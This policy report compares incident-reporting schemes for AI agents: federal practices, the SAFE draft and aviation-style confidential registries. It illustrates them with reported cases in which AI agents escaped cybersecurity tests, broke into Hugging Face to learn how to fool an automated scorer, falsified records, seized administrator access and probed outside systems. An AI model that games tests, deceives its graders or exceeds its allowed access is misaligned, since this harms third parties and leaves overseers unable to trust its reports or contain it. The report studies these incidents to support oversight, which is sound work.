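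Under Practice 9, organisations should first meet their legal obligations, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA. They can then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why. An ordinary cybersecurity report might describe only which server the agent entered and what it took, which does little to explain why it went there.

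The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes Practice 10 as sharing details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies also advise bringing in independent forensic auditors.

Nobody can be fined for ignoring this guidance, but the law firm expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them could count against a company in court. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The trade publication MeriTalk notes that NIST's road map has no deadlines.

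### The White House process

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published its account of the visa applications and several other cases. The same day the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had created five days earlier, declared that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites an Axios report that the task force considers this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But the task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. Companies have a strong political reason to comply, but it is unclear whether the law requires them to.

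The details are still under discussion. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said two days later that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. In the visa case, he said, the government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

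The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so the deadline falls in the first half of February 2027, whether counted from its creation or its first meeting. One open question is how to check what companies report. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, vice-chair Scott Kupor suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance.

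At the AI task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure might report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. It has not announced a form, a fixed deadline, a definition of a reportable incident or a rule on publication.

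It also matters who receives the reports. CAISI has the technical role, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny division with a $10 million annual budget and no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political pressure could alter or mute its findings. A company might well be comfortable with that, but other developers would learn little from unpublished reports.

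### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The table below applies the rules described above to the breach. Only the first row and OpenAI's notification of the EU are on record, and the rest comes from a plain reading of the rules.

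| Channel | Reportable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials | Below the mandatory threshold |
| New York | Probably not, had the Act been in force | Same definition as California |
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Rules postponed, and a hacking test is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably; OpenAI notified EU authorities | The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
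| Federal guidance | Yes, but voluntary and issued three months later | Agents broke through limits on their task |
| White House demand | Yes, had it been made by then | Covers incidents involving a company's models |

Three of California's four triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. The fourth, on deception, is harder to rule out. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception arguably would not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack. But the agents would still have had to deceive OpenAI itself, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes openly can therefore fall outside the law even if it does more damage than one that hides what it is doing. This distinction is strange, because the developer's controls have failed in both cases.

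Companies may notify authorities as a precaution, so OpenAI's notification does not prove that EU law required it. The breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Article 55's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear that they would cover an identical breach involving only the unreleased model.

The federal definition fits well, although it is less clear whether the models' actions were "uninstructed". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue" because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, with access that it had allowed. Their actions are still best described as uninstructed, because OpenAI instructed them to score well on a test and did not instruct them to break into another company. The guidance refers to the intended scope of a task, which is narrower than its goal.

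### Deadlines and late discovery

None of these deadlines can make a company report an incident it has not noticed. Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic had known about it for only the last 9. Police complained about the delay, but 9 days would have met California's 15-day limit if the event had been reportable there. A 24-hour limit would have shortened the delay by only 8 days.

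Other cases look similar. According to the security executive writing in TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model caused in May. Shorter deadlines would help in an emergency, but requiring companies to search their evaluation logs regularly would probably help more in cases like these. Without that requirement, a strict deadline may give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because the deadline starts running only when they find one.

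### Should near-misses be reportable?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting regimes cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near-misses. It notes that the public learned of recent cases from independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government evaluators and the developers' own disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Some of the voluntary investigations that followed produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. GovAI concludes that future events could reveal serious failures without triggering any duty to report them or share what investigators learn.

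Extending the duty to internal testing and extending it to near-misses raise different problems. Including internal testing changes where a reportable event can happen. California already does this to a degree, since its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported because its consequences were not severe enough, so a law that covered every internal test but kept California's thresholds would still not have required a report. Including near-misses lowers the threshold itself, so it would change far more and produce far more reports.

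*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a much broader trigger for notification. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the system's risk to national security is acceptably low. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the developer had claimed that agents could not reach the internet from a test machine, one successful connection would be reportable even if nothing else happened. The agency could then investigate and require other developers to strengthen their security.

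This approach usefully ties reporting to the assumptions on which safety depends, so nobody has to wait for harm before reporting. The drawback is that the developer writes the claims, and a company that promises little would have little to report. Someone outside the company would need to insist on specific claims.

The main objection to wider duties, and a serious one, is that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. If each of the roughly 30 cases disclosed between July and October came with 300 near-misses, the upper estimate from medicine, there would be 9,000 near-misses in four months, or about 75 a day. CAISSI could not properly examine that many reports on its present budget. The ratio for AI may be much lower or higher. It could be higher because an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action can produce hundreds of blocked attempts in an afternoon.

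Large numbers of reports also make the important ones harder to notice. If a company risks a penalty for leaving something out, its lawyers will tell it to file everything, and a warning about a real escape will arrive among thousands of reports of failed logins. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem inside companies, where staff have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts. A wider duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports easier to submit.

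These are good arguments against sending every near-miss to an authority within 72 hours, but a law could set a narrower duty. It could require a prompt individual report only when an agent got past at least one control and a later safeguard, or luck, prevented harm. Routine blocked attempts could be reported as quarterly counts by type. The Code of Practice already allows a modest version of this, since signatories may use one report to cover similar serious incidents that occur close together. The federal definition of a near-miss would need tightening before reporting became compulsory, because "reasonably foreseeable" risk could describe most tests of a capable agent.

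Under this design, GovAI's case seems stronger than the objection, at least for the few companies that train frontier models, because they already have the logs and the authorities currently hear about too little. The objection seems more persuasive for the thousands of businesses that only use agents. Many could not tell a near-miss from an ordinary error, and requiring all of them to report would probably take more effort than the information would justify.

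## Confidential registries

Companies and their staff might report more near-misses if nobody could use the reports against them. Aviation has relied on this idea since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The main proposal for an AI equivalent, from August 2026, cites ASRS as a model.

### Why pilots report to NASA

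In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call and told their company about it, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. NASA now says the United incident foreshadowed the crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. But a pilot who reported a mistake would be admitting it to the agency that can fine pilots and suspend their licences. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked NASA to act as a third party because NASA was a research organisation with no regulatory or enforcement authority. NASA agreed partly because the reports would give its researchers a steady supply of data on human error. The FAA still pays for the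 system and provides the protection from penalties, while NASA handles the reports.

### From report to database

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina, describes the kind of event ASRS is meant to collect. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. Accascina thought the controller had cleared him to enter restricted airspace, when he had to stay out of it. He flew through a corner of the airspace, nothing else happened, and he filed a report.

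A report like his arrives online or by post. An *identity strip* at the top of the form gives the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date and time. Two analysts then read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and check it for anything urgent. The program's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record, which in a case like Accascina's could include both the pilot's and the controller's accounts.

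The analysts also look for reports of crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. NASA sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. These reports keep the names of the people who filed them.

ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous because an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something, such as the exact words the pilot heard. NASA therefore keeps the reporter's name and number until the analysis is finished. It then sends the identity strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy, so it has no name to disclose if someone demands one.

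De-identifying a report takes more than deleting names. An unusual aircraft at a small airport on a particular day could identify its pilot, but readers might learn nothing from a record without the aircraft, place or weather. NASA therefore has people with operational experience decide case by case what to remove (NASA, 2021). After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

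Because NASA destroys the originals, nobody can reopen a case or check NASA's summary against what the reporter wrote. That matters less for a misheard radio call than for an AI incident whose cause may become clear months later. An AI registry would probably need a way for a reporter to add to a record, such as a random number that only the reporter holds.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA can alert the responsible organisation without identifying the reporter, but it cannot order a fix. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023. After an alert that year about its taxiway markings, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA also publishes extracts from reports in a public monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

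The system received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023. A new AI registry is unlikely to receive numbers like these in its first years.

### The limited waiver of penalties

ASRS reporters have two kinds of protection. A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using their reports in enforcement actions, except for information about crimes and accidents. The FAA may still learn of a violation in another way, such as from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. In that case the reporter can rely on a waiver, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

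- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that showed a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned identity strip serves as proof that the last condition was met. The waiver applies only to FAA penalties, so an injured passenger could still sue. According to the document that contains the waiver, its contents do not have the force of law.

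### Kinds of failure, but not rates

A voluntary registry can show that a failure happens and in what circumstances, but not how often, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to file them as well as on the number of events. Suppose a registry collects reports from businesses that use AI agents, and two failures are common. Agents send confidential emails to the wrong person, which staff consider an embarrassing slip and rarely report. Agents also use passwords that nobody gave them, which alarms people more and is probably reported more often.

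| | Actual events | Share reported | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected emails, year 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Unauthorised passwords, year 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Unauthorised passwords, year 2 | 80 | 90% | 72 |

In year 1 the registry receives more reports about passwords than about misdirected emails, although misdirected emails are ten times as common. It then sends a warning about passwords. Businesses fix some of the problem, but they also become better at noticing and reporting it. Password reports rise by 20% while actual password incidents fall by 20%, so anyone judging the warning by the number of reports would conclude that it had failed.

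If the reports are accurate, they still show that both failures occur, and they give a minimum count for each if no event was counted twice. To estimate a rate, the registry would need logs from a known set of runs, like the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic searched.

The same problem affects aviation. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so reports most likely fell because there were fewer flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference entry, says that people commonly treat ASRS data as statistically valid, which they are not.

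### The SAFE draft

In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops shared tools for AI safety and cyber defence. On 4 August its members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting security incidents and near-misses involving AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on the draft. In early September the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE had no reports or lessons to publish.

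Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three main triggers. Members would report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near-misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a member would have to report an event even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. That rule is clearly a response to the summer's escapes from test environments. But the invented tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not meet any of the three main triggers, because anyone may send the police a tip and the model did not break into anything.

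Members would have to preserve detailed evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories of evidence, including human approvals, and warns that institutions relying on such evidence could miss events that lack it. Incidents at small businesses that keep few logs could easily be missed this way. SAFE should accept incomplete reports from these businesses and note what is missing.

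The deadlines are short. The 72-hour limit in the table comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the others appear in Axios' account.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
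| 90 days | Provide an update on remedies |

The public report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". If the company alone decides when these apply, it could use them to justify almost any delay.

SAFE's supporters are partly mistaken in comparing it to ASRS. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, but ASRS does not investigate accidents. It passes accident reports on with the names attached. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent could act as its flight recorder. ASRS, however, works mainly from what people write and tell its analysts. Flight recorders are used in formal accident investigations, which carry no general promise of confidentiality.

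In aviation terms, an agent that breaks into another company's servers is more like an accident than a misheard radio call. Most of SAFE's main triggers are therefore events that the aviation system would exclude from its protections. SAFE also requires its members to tell the affected organisation immediately and, in many cases, the public within a month. Victims should hear quickly, but once they do, the registry cannot keep the reporter's identity from the people most likely to sue.

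The draft has no safe harbour, a rule that would limit the penalties faced by those who report incidents or the legal use of their reports against them. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes a line under which "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same logs that SAFE asks members to preserve. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that companies wanted to share and had pushed back very little. Companies may be less eager when they have a costly failure to report.

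SAFE's neutrality is another concern. Under the draft, governance would be independent, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face. Several of these companies sell security products, and SAFE would recommend security controls to the whole industry, whereas NASA has no comparable interest in which remedy an airline buys.

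### ECRI's health-care network

ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, has run a confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972, four years before ASRS began. On 25 August 2026, it extended the network to errors, malfunctions and near-misses involving AI tools in patient care (ECRI, 2026). For example, a nurse could report that an AI scribe, which writes notes from a conversation with a patient, had recorded the wrong drug, even if a doctor corrected the note in time.

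ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators. Getting an answer to their own problem gives people a good reason to report again.

| Step | ASRS | SAFE draft | ECRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Individuals | Member organisations | Health-care staff and organisations |
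| Recipient | NASA | A new exchange | ECRI |
| Screening | Two analysts read every report | Analysis for recurring failures | Experts investigate every report |
| Follow-up | Analysts may phone the reporter | Member reports on remedies within 90 days | ECRI shares its findings with the reporter |
| Identity | NASA returns the identity strip and destroys the original | Confidential report, then a public one when appropriate | Confidential |
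| Warnings | De-identified alerts | Notices to affected organisations; shared controls | Hazard reports |
| Public lessons | Database and newsletter | Guidance, where appropriate | Yearly lists of top hazards |
| Penalties | Limited FAA waiver | No safe harbour | No waiver announced |

The extended network is operating, but ECRI's announcement included no count of AI reports and no lessons from them. ECRI did publish a survey of 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may not be representative, so these figures are only a rough guide. The 35% who were unsure are a bigger problem for a registry, because people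 cannot report errors they do not recognise.

Reports to ECRI mostly describe products that someone else made. A hospital that reports a faulty AI scribe does not expose its own trade secrets, although it may reveal that its staff relied on the tool too much. ECRI is therefore a better precedent than ASRS for businesses that use AI. But a hospital usually cannot see the model's logs or training, so ECRI still needs the manufacturer's help to find the cause.

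### Sharing within closed groups

Two other schemes already operate, mainly for specialists. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Organisations report incidents to MITRE, which shares anonymised data with trusted contributors. MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Its members included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), those four companies were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance in October 2026.

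The Forum therefore connects the companies with the most to tell each other. Because the agreement covers sharing among members, outsiders cannot judge how much members share, or whether anyone warned the others about insecure test environments before July 2026. Members also have no independent analyst to consult and must rely on their rivals.

OpenAI runs its own cybersecurity consortium, Defense Factory, whose supporters include Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*. If each group keeps its lessons to itself, the AI industry could repeat the failure of 1974, with lessons held inside several groups of companies instead of one airline.

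### How well the aviation model fits AI

Kris Shrishak argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that AI should have a system for reporting near-misses like the one pilots use. Events since then have strengthened his argument. A reader's comment under Accascina's article mentions that a cloud firewall caught ROME, an agent developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, acting outside its limits. Its developers at first took the event for an ordinary security incident. They reported it as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the press overlooked it for months. A confidential registry could have sent other laboratories a one-paragraph alert.

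In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, a security executive predicts that near-misses will be the most valuable reports. When an agent probes a boundary and fails, there is usually no patch to issue and no victim to complain, so other developers never hear about it.

The same reader also makes the best argument against the analogy. Controllers can see an aircraft stray into the wrong airspace whether or not its pilot reports it. Pilots file partly because the FAA may already know, which makes the waiver useful. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its internal tests this way, so a company that stays silent will usually face no penalty and has little to gain from a waiver. An AI registry would work much better alongside audits or required log searches that gave companies a realistic chance of being caught.

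Aviation also differs because individuals file the reports. A pilot can fill in a form that evening, and the pilot's own licence is at risk. At an AI company, lawyers and managers may decide whether to report, and they have to consider lawsuits, customers and the share price. The waiver's conditions would also suit companies poorly. One adverse finding would exclude a company with thousands of employees from the waiver for five years, even if the next mistake came from an unrelated team. The 10-day limit would lead to arguments over when a company "should have" noticed an event in logs that nobody had read.

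An engineer at an AI company is a closer equivalent to a pilot in an aviation reporting system than the company is. A registry could accept reports from employees without their employer's approval, which would reduce the company's power to decide what counts as a near-miss. But employees would need legal protection against retaliation, and a report on an unusual event might contain enough detail for managers to guess who wrote it.

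Commercial rivalry may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. Competing airlines use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so a warning about a confusing taxiway helps all of them and reveals little about any one. AI companies also share some problems, such as a test machine with an unexpected internet connection, which is dangerous whichever model is running on it. Reports about training methods or new capabilities would be much harder to share because they could help a competitor. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, acknowledged in Tech.eu's article that some companies will always ask whether sharing is in their own interest.

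Confidentiality is harder to protect when there are only a few frontier developers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 408 reports per working day in 2023, which makes any one of them hard to trace. But if only a few companies could have trained the model involved in an AI incident, a description of the incident may identify the developer even if it doesn't name the company.

Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to an international public institution. He wants public-interest bodies to help define the categories from the start, because changing them later will be harder. He also proposes a sensible default of keeping reports confidential and making lessons public. Exceptions would be narrow and time-limited, and someone other than the affected company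 could review them.

A federal hub could serve as the missing public body, but only if it kept reporting separate from enforcement. The 2025 proposal based on national security cases would give both jobs to one agency. That could work well in an emergency, but the FAA deliberately separated these roles by having NASA collect reports. NIST, which already invites voluntary reports, is closer to NASA because it is not a regulator. However, a company may hesitate to give it confidential information while staff at its AI centre report informally to the White House.

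The aviation model fits near-misses and hazards best, especially containment failures that several developers could share. A registry could promise real confidentiality for these, since no victim needs to know who was involved. When an agent has harmed an outsider or entered their systems, the developer should notify that person or organisation and publish an account of what happened. SAFE would do better to separate these two kinds of report and ask lawmakers for a safe harbour only for near-misses and hazards.

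## Rapid public reports on single incidents

A developer whose AI agent has entered someone else's systems can publish immediately with incomplete facts or wait until it can fully explain what happened. Air-accident investigators have long avoided this choice by publishing an early report with the facts they have and a fuller one later.

### The aviation model

International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of a serious accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes it. The report covers what investigators have found so far and leaves out the probable cause, which usually comes in a final report a year or two later.

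On 5 January 2024, for example, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 a few minutes after take-off. The NTSB published its preliminary report 32 days later. Investigators inferred from the lack of damage around the bolt holes that four bolts were missing before the panel moved. They did not yet know who had left them out, and they were still looking for factory records of the work. The cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the flight, so that evidence was lost. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. Airlines could check the bolts on their own aircraft without waiting 17 months for that finding.

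The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes independently of the airline and the manufacturer, which supply experts and documents but do not write the report. AI has no equivalent body. When an AI agent gets out of a test environment, the company that ran the test usually holds the logs, leads the investigation and writes the account.

### The parts of a rapid report

A rapid incident report on an AI system needs seven parts:

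- *Timeline*: what happened and when, including when the developer noticed and when it told the people affected.
- *What is established*: facts that logs or witnesses confirm directly.
- *What is inferred*: conclusions such as a motive or a cause, with the reasons for them.
- *Evidence examined*: which logs and how many runs the investigators looked at, and who selected them.
- *Evidence missing*: lost or unreliable records, and topics that nobody looked into.
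- *Corrective steps*: what the developer has already changed, kept apart from what it plans to change.
- *Promise of an update*: a date for the next version, and a list of changes when it appears.

Readers need to know what evidence was examined to judge the rest of a report, but authors can easily leave it out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) handled this well after agents in one of its own tests acted outside their limits in late July 2026. It reported that it had run the challenge 122 times and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs (about 8%). It explained that these were not 19 separate incidents, since most came from a single agent pursuing one line of activity. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* called the same actions "attacks". From the count of 19 alone, a reader could easily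 have assumed that 19 agents had acted out of scope.

Updates are just as important, because first reports change. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI revised its report of the July breach to add that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that Astra, then its next model, was not involved. An edit to one of the early reports weakened a strong claim about answer keys. Dubach does not consider these changes failures, but thinks changing a claim silently would be one.

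The statement about Astra also needed a later qualification. In August OpenAI disclosed that a different model from the same family had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, separately from the Hugging Face breach. The earlier statement was still true, but it had probably reassured some readers more than it should have.

### Three accounts of the Hugging Face breach

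Hugging Face published first, disclosing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI also did not know who was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

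Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about one of its own cybersecurity tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day, and Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July.

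Two longer reports followed on 26 August, one of them OpenAI's own technical report. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model to analyse the data, and they valued that use at about $400,000.

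| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 16 and 27 July | 21 July and 26 August | 26 August |
| Period covered | 9–13 July | May to July | 26 June–13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Evidence | Its own logs, plus agent logs recovered from an outside system | Its own systems and logs; the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, all supplied by OpenAI; talks with nine researchers |
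| Main findings | About 17,600 actions by the intruder | An internal research model drove most of the breach; early signals could have led to a faster response | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Motive | Finding answers to the test | Solving the test's tasks | Mainly learning how the automated scorer worked |
| Stated gaps | At first, whose agent it was | Review of its response to alignment incidents unfinished | Safeguards, extent of the damage and OpenAI's response all out of scope |

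The accounts agree on the central dates. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI gives the same dates. But the accounts begin at different points. The first action Hugging Face recovered was on 9 July, so its logs show an attack lasting a few days. OpenAI's report begins about two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed.

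In between, OpenAI had at least two chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research environment. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were leaving each other messages, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took the store offline and reported the vulnerability to its maker, but cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings.

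### The disagreement over motive

Hugging Face and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents were looking in the company's datasets for answers to their test. An employee who worked on the timeline thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to find answers. The agents wrongly believed that this scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. Many had also concluded that their target was impossible to solve in the intended way, which was true of 30–40% of the test's targets by the estimate Wijk and colleagues cite.

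The two explanations imply different remedies. If the agents wanted answers, a developer could move the answer keys somewhere safer. If they were trying to deceive a scorer because the task was impossible, hiding the keys would achieve little, and the developer should remove impossible tasks and investigate why its models cheat on them.

The second explanation is better supported, because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, while Hugging Face worked mostly from traces the agents had left behind. It is not certain, however, because there was too much material to read by hand and the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also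 contained records that agents had falsified. Those the investigators found were all small and obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Anyone who runs a similar test can act on the answer, but it also directs attention away from the model.

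METR had proposed a broader inquiry into whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the root causes, according to The Decoder. It accepted that such an inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The August investigation was narrower and did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

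OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The authors had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without explanation. One cut they marked concerned how the main model was trained and used, a subject an outsider might have had a lot to say about. This arrangement is much better than silent editing, but the company under investigation still makes the final decision on the content.

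The scope of the outside investigation affects how much its report supports OpenAI's. OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators did not confirm this, although the two reports came out on the same day. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit.

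The investigators checked whether they had enough data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample would make the agents look more uniformly hostile than they were. On a later visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents in them had used the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They had planned to stay for two days. Reporting then would have been quicker, but they revised their report substantially after each return visit.

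### Two reports on the Epoch AI case

In the autumn case, the tester, Trajectory Labs, and the affected organisation, Epoch AI, published on the same day. Epoch is a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Trajectory tests models for unwanted behaviour, and in October 2026 it asked agents for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory told the agents never to give up, and that they went looking for the answers on Epoch's live website.

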